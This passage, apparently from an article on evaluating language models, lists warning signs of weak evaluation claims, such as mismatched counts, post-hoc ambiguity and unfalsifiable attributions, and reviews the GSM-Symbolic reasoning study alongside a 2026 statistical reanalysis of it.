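- The report gives an average over formulations but not the worst result. Two sets of tasks can have similar averages for different reasons. NIST found that a group of models scored roughly 83% on both word problems about tables and questions about logical validity, but their answers to any one table question were more consistent.
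- The sample size counts answers, while the claim is about new wordings.
- The numerator and denominator count different things. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which said that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers couldn't work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.
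- The results section says "refused", but the summary says "knows" or "has learned".
- The evaluators call a formulation ambiguous only after the model has failed on it.
- No possible result would have counted against the attribution, because the evaluators could explain any failure by a different context or belief state.
- The claim is so narrow that nothing follows from it about any case the evaluators didn't test.

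Overly coarse claims can understate models' abilities as well as overstate them. In 2025 Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, a test made by changing the names and numbers in 100 school maths questions to produce 50 variants of each. The researchers found that all 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the variants, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and treated the 100 original questions, rather than the 5,000 variants, as the sample. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change, and for five of them the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats.

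The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, so some required harder arithmetic. These results undermine the general claim that the models can't reason. They don't show that the other twelve models are robust, because a test with 100 questions can miss a small but real drop.
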